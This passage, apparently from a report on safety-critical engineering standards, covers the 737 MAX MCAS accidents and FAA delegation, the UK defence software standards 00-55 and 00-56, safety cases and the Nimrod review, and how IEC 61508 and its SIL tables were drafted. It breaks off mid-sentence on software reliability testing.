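In the simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not reproduce the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts at once would affect pilots.

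The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was misaligned by about 21 degrees. On the flight before the crash, a different crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to work out that they should switch off the electric trim. They then landed safely at their destination.

On the accident flight the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. The captain kept control through repeated activations and then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little each time. Holding the nose up eventually took more than 100 pounds of force, above the regulatory maximum of 75.

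The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight recorder shows the electric trim working again about 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds after the pilots' last brief trim input, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted manufacturers to reassess the MAX and other airliners, taking into account every alert that a failure could cause. It wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then to require their use. It also asked for systems that help pilots see which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating how likely human error was with a particular design.

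### Correct software, unsafe requirements

Boeing's engineers specified that MCAS should command nose-down trim when its sensor read above the threshold, stop at the limit, and act again five seconds after the pilots' trim input if the reading was still high. The software did this on both flights. A tester working from those requirements would have passed it. DO-178 calls for tests with abnormal inputs, but software that isn't required to compare the two sensors will treat a plausible false reading as normal.

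The MAX also had a different fault, one that checking software against requirements should catch. Boeing's description of the aircraft included an alert for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on the Lion Air aircraft, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the problem before the MAX entered service. KNKT found that without the alert, the failure was harder for pilots and mechanics to diagnose.

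The first three safety issues in a review by the FAA (2022) are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of trim it could apply. Boeing dealt with all three by changing the requirements. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column.

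### Delegated certification

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to private individuals and companies. Boeing has had delegated authority since 2009, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing employees acting for the FAA could decide whether parts matched the approved design and whether a new design complied with the airworthiness standards. They could also issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. JATR counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45, including 24 engineers, in the FAA office that oversaw it.

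The FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for accepting the system safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated that too.

The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Boeing briefed FAA flight-test staff on the extension to low speeds and updated one system description it gave the FAA. But it did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

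From March 2016, Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it was automatic and crews would not normally encounter it. The FAA agreed. According to JATR, this left the FAA board that sets training requirements without a full understanding of MCAS.

The case for delegation is that regulators have neither the staff nor the specialist knowledge to check everything themselves. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the practice was extensive well before the MAX. KNKT cites a 2011 audit by a US inspector general that found designees at one manufacturer had made about 90% of the compliance decisions for a new aircraft. JATR accepted that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. But it criticized the FAA for having too few experienced engineers on the project, and it reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for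 the FAA. Those employees also had to try to resolve problems inside Boeing before taking them to the FAA's experts.

JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. An experienced outsider might have questioned the single sensor and the higher limit. But the FAA seems less likely to have questioned Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, because they matched its own guidance.

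### Disagreements over cause

Investigators agree that false sensor readings and MCAS were central to both accidents, but they disagree about the crew's role in the Ethiopian crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian final report of December 2022, which attributes the accident to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. AIN (2022) reported that the NTSB wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust, and the airline's failure to prepare its pilots.

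AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that the French agency held a similar view. Both agencies also thought a bird had hit the sensor, whereas the Ethiopians suspected a production defect. The NTSB added that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft. But the dispute does little to justify the hazard assessment, whose rating depended on crews handling the failure promptly. If a crew whose airline had received instructions still mishandled it, that is more evidence against the rating.

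*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, goes further than JATR. It blames Boeing's assumptions and lack of transparency, and "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. It argues that if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash within five months, the regulatory system is broken.

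JATR was less sure that the aircraft had complied. It questioned how Boeing had shown compliance with the stall-testing rules and found many instances where Boeing's process fell short of the SAE development guidelines the company had agreed to follow. If JATR was right, better rules would solve only part of the problem.

### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with their work. The FAA also cannot delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind those findings.

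Putting the law into practice has been slow. The law requires manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA issued the rule for this requirement in 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply. In 2024 it also updated its main rule on system safety assessments, more than 20 years after an advisory group had recommended changes.

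The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were still uncertified then, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements.

The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. It stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them for some of these aircraft, with Boeing and FAA staff taking alternate weeks.

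## British military software: Defence Standards 00-55 and 00-56

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) bought its software from contractors, so it could write its own standards and impose them by contract, whereas aircraft makers and their suppliers had to agree to the text of DO-178 in committee. The MoD issued two interim standards in 1991. Defence Standard 00-56 covered hazard analysis and how to classify systems by the danger they posed. Defence Standard 00-55 covered safety-critical software and went further than DO-178 by requiring contractors to specify such software in mathematical notation and prove that the code met the specification.

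### Who wrote the standards

Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, traces both standards to work inside the MoD in the early 1980s. The subject became more urgent in 1986, when a government advisory council publicly expressed concern about software in safety-critical applications.

In April 1989 a defence minister, Tim Sainsbury, told Parliament that the MoD preferred to use international standards but had found none adequate. He added that IEC had started work on its own standard only later, and that MoD officials were consulting the British members of IEC's working group to keep the two texts as close as possible (Hansard, 1989). In another answer earlier that month, he had left open how far formal methods would be compulsory (Hansard, 1989).

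The draft of 00-55 went out for comment in May. Sean Matthews, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh University, saw a copy and listed its rules from memory in RISKS Digest (1989), an online forum on the dangers of computers. Matthews believed that Praxis, the software company where Martyn Thomas worked, had advised on the draft. Praxis specialised in the methods that the standard would make compulsory.

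Drafting of 00-56 began in early 1989 because 00-55 applied only to safety-critical software, which first had to be identified. Geary, an MoD engineer, reports in *Safety Management* (1991) that the drafters started from a large defence contractor's existing procedures. The MoD tried the first draft on live projects and found that its safety classification was too simple. Experience on those projects also contradicted some of the comments the MoD had received about the draft's style.

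A civil system can usually be made safe by stopping it or handing control to a person. But if the gun that is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles shuts itself down, a missile may sink the ship. Civil standards mostly avoid this problem. The revised 00-56 addressed it by letting engineers weigh the hazards a system created against the hostile acts it defended against.

### What a proof shows

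A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. As an illustration, suppose that a ship's gun would fire into the deck if it pointed too low. The program receives a requested angle and the lowest safe angle, and then sets the gun:

if request < lowest then angle := lowest, otherwise angle := request

The specification is that the angle must never be less than the lowest safe angle. The program can take only two paths, so the proof has two cases:

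- If the request is below the lowest safe angle, the program sets the angle equal to the lowest safe angle, which meets the specification.
- Otherwise the request is at least the lowest safe angle. The program sets the angle equal to the request, which also meets the specification.

Those cases cover every possible pair of numbers, whereas testers could try only some. If the programmer had typed ">" instead of "<", the proof would fail in the second case, because the program would pass on requests that were too low.

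Programs with loops take more work to prove correct. The engineer has to find a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. A complete proof must also show that the loop ends. Without that, the proof is only partial. It shows that any answer the program gives will be right, but the program might never give one.

A proof can't show that the specification is what people wanted. A program that always set the gun to the lowest safe angle would also meet the specification above, but the gun would be useless. The specification needs a second clause requiring the angle to equal the requested angle whenever that is safe. The number for the lowest safe angle may also be wrong. If the shipyard later bolts a taller hatch to the deck, the proof will still be valid, but the gun may hit the hatch. For the same reason, a proof that the MCAS software met its requirements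 would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

The proof also doesn't cover the compiler, the processor or the machinery that moves the gun. Matthews noticed that the draft of 00-55 did not require anyone to verify the compiler or the processor.

### Industry's objections

*The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that several defence companies tried to persuade the MoD to withdraw the draft. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (2004), Amey recalls industry representatives queuing up at the interim standard's launch in Malvern to say that it would not work and should not even be tried. Amey complains that they offered no other way of improving software. Both accounts have an author from Praxis, a company that sold formal methods. Thomas co-founded it and Amey worked there.

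Matthews, a critic who was not a contractor, welcomed the requirement for formal specification but called the draft naive about what formal methods could achieve at the time. The draft demanded machine-readable proofs, a single processor, no assembly language and no interrupts (signals that make a processor break off to deal with something else) apart from a regular clock. Matthews thought nobody would build a fly-by-wire aircraft under those rules, and feared that forcing formal verification on industry too soon might discredit the technique.

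Praxis's experience supported the objection about skills. It found that computer science graduates could begin to read a formal specification after a five-day course, but learned to write good ones only by working on a project alongside experienced people. Few companies had such people. Tools were also scarce. Jones and Thomas say Praxis had almost none for the notations it used to specify whole systems, which limited its ability to carry out proofs.

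The cost depended heavily on when the work was done. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the regulator required formal verification of about 100,000 lines of protection software that Westinghouse had developed without a formal specification. More than 80 people worked on the analysis, which took from 1989 to 1993 and cost £7 million. In a review, the station's owner attributed the high cost largely to translating the specifications into mathematical notation by hand.

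The MoD made 00-55 mandatory for SHOLIS, a system that works out whether a helicopter can safely manoeuvre from a particular ship in the current wind and sea. Praxis wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language designed for proof. Amey reports that proof found more errors per hour of work than unit testing. Proofs about the specification exposed subtle flaws before anyone had written code. No errors were reported in sea trials or early service.

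Some problems did not appear until acceptance testing. For example, the system had to keep working while somebody replaced a circuit board, a requirement the engineers could not express in Z. The proofs were also partial, because nobody proved that the program would always finish. SHOLIS showed that one of the country's most experienced contractors could follow 00-55 at a reasonable cost, but not whether the rest of the industry could.

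Some buyers were also wary of setting a precedent. Thomas attended a meeting at NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, where someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always expect evidence that strong. Industry had more success resisting a formal methods requirement in IEC 61508. The standard recommends formal methods for SIL 4 software, and Jones and Thomas say major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory.

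### From prescribed methods to goals

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) at first resisted pressure to drop the requirement for formal methods. Issue 2 of 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), kept it and added examples from SHOLIS.

The change came through 00-56. McDermid, in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, links the proposals to rework it to industry's experience with the existing standards and to the MoD's wider reform of its standards. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra add a technical argument in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. They say that following accepted practice works well where technology is stable and people have long experience of it, but where technology changes quickly they prefer goal-based standards, as Holloway and Thomas did in the dispute over DO-178C.

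Bishop and his colleagues at Adelard, a consultancy specialising in safety cases, put these ideas into the software part of the new 00-56. The MoD also consulted industry, as Hamilton (2005) describes in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*.

The goal-based version came out as an interim standard in December 2004 and lost its interim status with Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007). Issue 4 lets contractors choose their method of hazard analysis, but they must show that it is suitable. They must reduce every risk to as low as reasonably practicable. They may drop or replace a requirement if the responsible MoD official agrees and the change weakens neither safety nor the evidence for it. They must also produce a safety case, which the standard defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for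 a given use in a given environment.

The MoD declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005, expecting 00-56 to provide guidance on software. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. Project teams had trouble judging whether software was safe enough, including the software in the engine controls and cockpit displays of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter. Meanwhile 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and the MoD decided to bring it back. The new version covers "programmable elements", which include complex electronics as well as software, and it recommends civil standards such as DO-178 instead of requiring proof. Suppliers and project teams had apparently found the freedom to choose a method less useful without guidance on what the MoD would accept.

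### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases developed in British industries where an accident could kill many people and each plant was different. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Britain began licensing commercial nuclear sites, and operators had to satisfy inspectors that their particular plant was safe. From 1984, operators of the most hazardous chemical sites had to submit written safety reports.

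The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that operators be required to identify the major hazards on each installation and show that those hazards were under control. Regulations in 1992 made an accepted safety case a condition of operating. Cullen wanted operators to think about their own installations instead of working through detailed government rules.

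### Claim, argument and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Large claims are broken into smaller ones until each can be supported directly. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument for DO-178.

For the ship's gun, the top claim might be that the gun will not fire into the ship. Three smaller claims could support it:

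| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program never sets an angle below the lowest safe angle | Formal proof |
| The lowest safe angle is right for this ship | Measurements of the deck and everything on it |
| The gun moves to the angle the program sets | Trials at sea |

According to the argument, these are enough because the gun can hit the ship only if the program sets too low an angle, the limit is wrong or the gun does not follow the command. A reviewer can challenge that reasoning directly, for example by pointing out that the crew may be able to move the gun by hand. The formal proof, which 00-55 had treated as central, supports only one of the three claims.

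Bishop and colleagues generally prefer arguments that follow fixed rules, such as proofs, to statistical ones, and prefer both to arguments from staff experience or compliance with a standard. They also recommend adding claims about the safety case itself, such as that its evidence is good enough. In the cases they reviewed, the link between evidence and claims was often weak.

Rushby points out that most of these arguments cannot be conclusive, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and that there is no agreed method for judging how strong they are. People must judge this themselves, and they tend to notice evidence for what they already believe. AI developers who have adopted safety cases face the same difficulty.

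### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister appointed by the government to investigate, published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that escaping fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, and that the danger had been part of the design for decades.

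BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with the MoD's project team between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought this work had been the best chance to find the danger before the accident. But those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and they treated the safety case as a paper exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and neither the MoD team nor QinetiQ examined the work properly before accepting it.

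The Nimrod case went wrong in a way that is a particular risk with safety cases, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. The second set of claims that Bishop and colleagues recommend would have drawn attention to the unfinished hazard analysis, provided that somebody willing to reject the case had checked those claims. Nimrod may still be weak evidence about well-prepared safety cases, since the missing hazard analysis was basic work that any safety standard would have required. It was also not a test of the revised 00-56, because the project began three years before the standard moved to goals.

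Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and written in-house by the organisations responsible for the aircraft. He also called for an independent regulator of military flying, and the MoD set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

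## Industrial control: how IEC 61508 was drafted

When the MoD told Parliament in April 1989 that it had found no adequate international standard, IEC was already working on what became IEC 61508. IEC set up the first group to look into such a standard in 1985 and published the first part in 1998. During those years, regulators, inspection companies and engineering societies in Britain, Germany and the United States were writing their own guidance, and much of it ended up in the standard.

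### Computers take over from relays

HSE and its American counterpart, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), first dealt with mechanical and electromechanical safety systems. EEJournal (2017) describes relays that opened valves and controlled pumps, with people in charge of them. Refineries had used computers for ordinary process control for years, but Brazendale says doubts about their reliability kept them out of direct safety roles. Companies began to change their minds in the 1980s because computers saved money and could test critical parts of a safety system far more often than a technician could.

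The ILO Encyclopaedia lists what went wrong in the early installations. Companies planned the change badly and did not properly specify what the new systems had to do for safety. They lacked good procedures for checking software, and some of the installation work was poor. Their documents did not always match the plant they had built, and there were doubts about whether the people doing the work were competent.

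Even a simple safety function became complicated once a computer carried it out. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) gives an example from a chemical plant. The computer was programmed to increase the flow of cooling water immediately after a catalyst went into the reactor. It was also programmed to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving everything else as it was. When a fault occurred just after the catalyst had gone in, the computer did not increase the cooling water, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped through the relief valve.

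The company had carried out a hazard analysis, but apparently nobody had asked what the rule would do at each point in the process, including the few moments when leaving things alone was dangerous.

### British, German and American guidance

In 1981 HSE published the booklet *Microprocessors in Industry*, which explained how the usual approach to industrial safety would have to change for computer-controlled plant. In 1987 it published longer guidelines on programmable electronic systems, the term engineers used for computers in control and safety roles. According to Brazendale, readers of the guidelines wanted a general standard, and this led to the IEC project. That can only be part of the explanation, because IEC had started looking into a standard two years before the guidelines came out.

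Germany's VDE 0801 standard was still a draft in 1995, but TÜV, a group of German inspection companies, was already using it to certify safety controllers, which are industrial computers built to run safety functions. A market for certificates therefore existed before there was an international standard.

Two American organisations were developing guidelines and standards for the process industries (chemicals, oil and gas). The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published guidelines in 1992. ISA, a society of instrument and automation engineers, received a proposal for a standard in the early 1980s but did not publish one until February 1996. Its committee originally covered only the controller that runs the safety logic, and added sensors and valves in the early 1990s. Leading members worked for plant owners such as Shell, Celanese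 and ExxonMobil. Vic Maggioli of DuPont chaired the committee for many years.

### Two working groups at IEC

*Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) reviews 25 years of attempts to write guidelines for these systems. The IEC began its project in September 1985 by setting up a task group to decide whether an international standard was feasible. Two working groups then wrote the text, with Working Group 9 covering software and Working Group 10 covering systems as a whole.

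Ron Bell was an engineer at the regulator HSE, which he had joined in 1976. Ron Bell Consulting says he chaired the task group, then one of the two working groups, and later one of the two teams that revised the standard. Britain also provides the secretariat of subcommittee 65A, the IEC body responsible for IEC 61508.

The draft was called IEC 1508 until IEC renumbered its standards in 1997. A version was in circulation by 1993, in seven parts:

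| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | General requirements, including the safety lifecycle |
| 2 | Hardware and complete systems |
| 3 | Software |
| 4 | Definitions |
| 5 | Examples of ways to determine a SIL |
| 6 | Guidelines for applying Parts 2 and 3 |
| 7 | Overview of techniques |

Wilson and Black report that by 1997, Parts 1, 3, 4 and 5 of IEC 61508 had become draft international standards, while Parts 2, 6 and 7 were a stage behind. IEC published the seven parts between 1998 and 2000, about 15 years after the task group first met. The project began because of worries about computers and software, but by then its scope had grown to cover every kind of electrical safety system, down to a single relay.

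### Who contributed what

The institutions involved give different accounts of where the ideas came from. exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, says the ISA committee and VDE 0801 provided much of the input. It gives HSE's guidelines only "some influence", but credits HSE's accident studies with promoting the idea of a safety lifecycle. ISA quotes Paul Gruhn, an American safety specialist, as saying that the ISA standard led to IEC's standards and that IEC started developing them in the mid-1990s. Gruhn's date is wrong, since a British minister was already discussing IEC's work in Parliament in 1989.

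Most of the British accounts come from people who worked at HSE, including Bell, Brazendale and Wilson. Bell (2017), in *Safety critical systems*, calls a later history of the subject essentially personal and not authoritative.

The German contribution is the easiest to trace. Brazendale says that Part 2 of the draft was similar in concept to the hardware sections of VDE 0801. The draft divided components into two types. Type A components fail in predictable ways and have good data on their failures, whereas Type B components, such as microprocessors, do not. The draft required more protection for Type B. At SIL 3, a system without a high level of self-diagnosis had to keep working with two faults present if it was built from Type B components, but with only one if it was built from Type A.

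Designers who did not want to calculate a failure probability could look up an acceptable design in a table. To reach SIL 2, for example, they could use one computer with a high level of self-diagnosis and test it every six months. Or they could use two computers with no self-diagnosis, either of which could shut down the plant, and test them every two months.

CCPS had developed a matrix for companies that preferred not to put numbers on risk. It gives the SIL based on a hazard's severity and likelihood, both described in words. ISA's contribution is harder to separate from the rest because its standard and the IEC draft were developed at the same time, and either committee could have borrowed from the other. The two texts were closely aligned by 1995. The clearest difference was that ISA's put less emphasis on safety management, which HSE considered essential.

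### The 34 incidents

HSE's published evidence for the lifecycle was its analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's summary, 60% of the failures were "built in" before the system went into use.

That figure combines mistakes in specification and design, which account for 20 of the 34 incidents, or 59%. Including installation mistakes would raise the total to 22, or 65%.

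Safety work has to begin before the design, because testing at the end cannot reveal a wrong specification, and it has to continue after the plant starts up, because later changes were the second most common cause of failure. Brazendale traced many of the failures to poor safety management. The drafters therefore put management and technical requirements in the same standard, which was unusual. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, covers only procedures, and most technical standards cover only tests.

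Brazendale's warning about the small sample was justified. Even if the 34 incidents had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share with causes built in before use would run from about 42% to 74%. The sample was probably not random. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that 22 of the incidents appeared only in summary, which leaves 12 that HSE wrote up in detail to show how simple precautions would have prevented them. HSE may well have chosen those 12 because they were instructive.

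The study also looked only at failures, so it could not show how many badly specified systems had run without trouble, or whether companies that followed a lifecycle had fewer incidents. The draft standard was circulating two years before HSE published the analysis, so the study may have done more to justify the lifecycle than to inspire it. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprinted the 1995 analysis unchanged and said that its findings still applied.

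### What the countries disagreed about

Wilson and Black, who worked for HSE and BP, say that most of the difficulties in drafting were not technical. Countries had different laws on risk and different relationships between companies and regulators. Practice also varied between industries, and owners worried that they might have to bring existing plants up to the new standard.

The drafters usually settled these disputes by wording requirements so that companies could meet them in several ways. Sometimes they put the alternatives in a non-binding annex. This made agreement possible, but Wilson and Black warn that the options are not all equally good and do not all satisfy the law in every country.

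Safety management was one of the disputed subjects because some countries thought it was outside the working group's remit. The drafters kept the requirements but reworded several paragraphs, changed the title to "Management of functional safety", and agreed to make clear that the requirements were about managing the technology properly.

If a company could claim that its ordinary control system almost never failed, it could argue that it needed no separate safety system. The draft therefore did not let anyone claim that a control system would cause a dangerous situation less often than once in 10 years, unless the system itself met the standard. Wilson and Black thought process companies might sometimes save money by building the control system to the standard, but they expected strong resistance to the idea.

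The group writing the version for the process industries also disagreed about whether to cover damage to the environment and to a company's own property. Some members thought protecting property was a matter for each company. One argument for including both was that it would create a larger market for equipment with a stated SIL and so bring prices down.

### Standards for particular industries

IEC designated IEC 61508 a basic safety publication. IEC committees that write standards for particular products or industries must use such publications where applicable, according to the draft third edition that BSI, Britain's national standards body, published for comment. Engineers can also use IEC 61508 directly where their industry has no standard of its own. IEC listed 21 other committees with an interest in that draft, including those for railways, nuclear power, household appliances and medical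 equipment.

Thirteen countries agreed to help write IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries. The same subcommittee was responsible for it, and ISA's committee actively participated. IEC published the standard in 2003, and a year later ISA adopted the text as the American standard with one sentence added. OSHA recognised both ISA's original standard and its replacement in letters as good engineering practice, which gave American inspectors a reason to expect companies to follow them.

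A different IEC committee wrote IEC 62061, a standard for machinery that came out in 2005. IEC replaced it in 2021 and published an amended version in March 2026 (IEC, 2026). European railway engineers use three CENELEC standards that share the idea of integrity levels. EN 50126 covers the overall process, EN 50128 covers software and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems. Carmakers eventually wrote their own standard, ISO 26262, with a different set of levels.

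Easton (2024) says in *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* that these standards helped because engineers could read them in their own industry's terms. In the early years, however, companies left IEC 61508 to their control and instrument engineers, so the people who understood the process and the machinery often had no part in choosing the SIL. Easton cites research suggesting that some safety functions were over- or under-engineered by as much as 50%. Over-engineering was hard to correct afterwards because a company with a hazardous plant would struggle to persuade its regulator that removing protection was an improvement.

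### SIL certificates

A SIL certificate usually covers one piece of equipment, such as a sensor, a valve or a safety controller. It lists the hardware and software versions and the safety functions that the certifier assessed, and the highest SIL for which the equipment is suitable.

It does not give the SIL of the finished safety function, which depends on all the equipment together. Suppose that a trip consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve, with these average probabilities of failure on demand:

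| Part | Probability of failure on demand | Level if taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 3 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Controller | 2 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Valve | 6 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Complete trip | 11 × 10⁻³ | SIL 1 |

The trip fails if any one of its parts fails, so the parts' failure probabilities add up. Three parts that each meet SIL 2 produce a trip that meets only SIL 1. The figures also depend on how often the owner tests the equipment and what conditions it works in, and the certifier may have assumed the best case.

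IEC 61508 requires a safety manual but not a certificate. In the manual, the manufacturer tells engineers how to use the equipment safely and gives its failure data. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) says that a product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply.

Private companies such as the TÜV firms, exida and Intertek do most of the certifying, but anyone may issue a certificate, and a certificate may cover only a few clauses of the standard. Certifiers can choose to have a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, check their competence and impartiality. The 61508 Association points out that some unaccredited companies issue good certificates, and that accredited companies sometimes issue poor ones because accreditors visit only occasionally and look at samples of the work.

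The association admits that certification "does not have the best reputation". Its example is a level sensor that runs on software. If the manufacturer asks the certifier to leave out the software part of the standard, or the software fails the assessment, the certifier should write a report on what it found and refuse a certificate. Buyers should also be wary of old certificates, because the manufacturer may since have changed the software or stopped following the procedures the certifier checked. Intertek (2026) advises buyers to always ask for the assessment reports behind a certificate.

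Even a careful certifier normally estimates how often a device will fail from a database of uncertified failure rates for ordinary components. The association therefore recommends that owners keep comparing the estimate with how the equipment performs in their own plant. It considers certification neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a product is free enough from systematic faults.

Certification grew into a substantial business after 2000. Process Online's *How functional safety helps to save lives* put the whole functional safety market at $850 million in 2007. ISA credits its own standard with starting the widespread use of certified controllers. Some people who wrote the standards also took roles in certification. Bell, for example, became chairman of a committee that safeguards the impartiality of exida's certification business.

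### Three editions

IEC planned the second edition for May 2008 but published it on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). The third edition has taken much longer. National committees received the first full draft in October 2022 and had until January 2023 to comment. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) told other safety engineers that parts of the draft would make some people "very unhappy".

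The next draft was open for voting from 14 February to 9 May 2025. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2 on 29 May 2026, according to *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, an entry from DPS, Albania's national standards body. Voting on the final drafts of Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an entry in Genorma's commercial catalogue of standards, still lists Part 1 as in development, and Parts 2 and 3 are at the same stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, almost 17 years after the second edition.

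The new Part 1 has more detailed requirements on competence and specifies how independent the people who check the work must be. It also mentions artificial intelligence, mainly to refer readers to other documents. The changes to Part 3 include new requirements for software tools and for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* also lists rules for reusing existing software. IEC published these rules as a separate document in 2016 and has now extended them to cover the two highest levels.

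## What a safety integrity level says about software

IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate a failure rate for the hardware of a safety function, but not for its software. For software, it only recommends techniques, and the recommendations get stronger as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises.

*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces this arrangement to HSE's guidelines of the 1980s. HSE introduced levels of safety integrity as a substitute for numbers because people thought that systematic failures, especially in software, could not be treated probabilistically. IEC 61508 then attached failure rates to the levels.

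The part of a program that carries out a safety function inherits that function's SIL, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) explain in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. If developers cannot show that this part is separate from the rest of the program, the rest inherits the SIL too. But nobody has to demonstrate that the software is reliable enough for the whole function to meet its target, and Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had.

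The omission is deliberate. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, an email to other safety engineers, Ladkin (2020) says that the standard instead gives hardware and software a "systematic capability". This is a qualitative grade of how suitable a component is for a function at a given SIL.

### The technique tables

These rows come from several tables in IEC (1997), a late draft of Part 3, which covers software. The 2010 edition revised some of the tables.

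| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only a safer subset of the programming language | No view | No view | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Analysing the code without running it | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Revalidating the complete system after a change | No view | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
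| Formal proof | No view | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Probabilistic testing | No view | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Using artificial intelligence to correct faults | No view | Advised against | Advised against | Advised against |

Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique, or use one that IEC advises against, must write down why and agree the reason with the assessor. Where a table lists alternative techniques, developers need to use only one. For example, IEC highly recommends formal methods for specifying the safety requirements of SIL 4 software, but it lists semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams, as an equally acceptable alternative.

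In the draft, IEC warns that no algorithm for combining the techniques in its tables will be right for every application, and that choosing from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. Assessors should also consider whether the developers fully understand their methods and whether those methods suit the problem.

Probabilistic testing means running the software on a random sample of the inputs it will receive in service and estimating its failure rate from the results. IEC recommends it most strongly at SIL 4, where it is least likely to show that the software meets its target failure rate.

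### How long a test would have to run

Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs a test so long that a program with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it:

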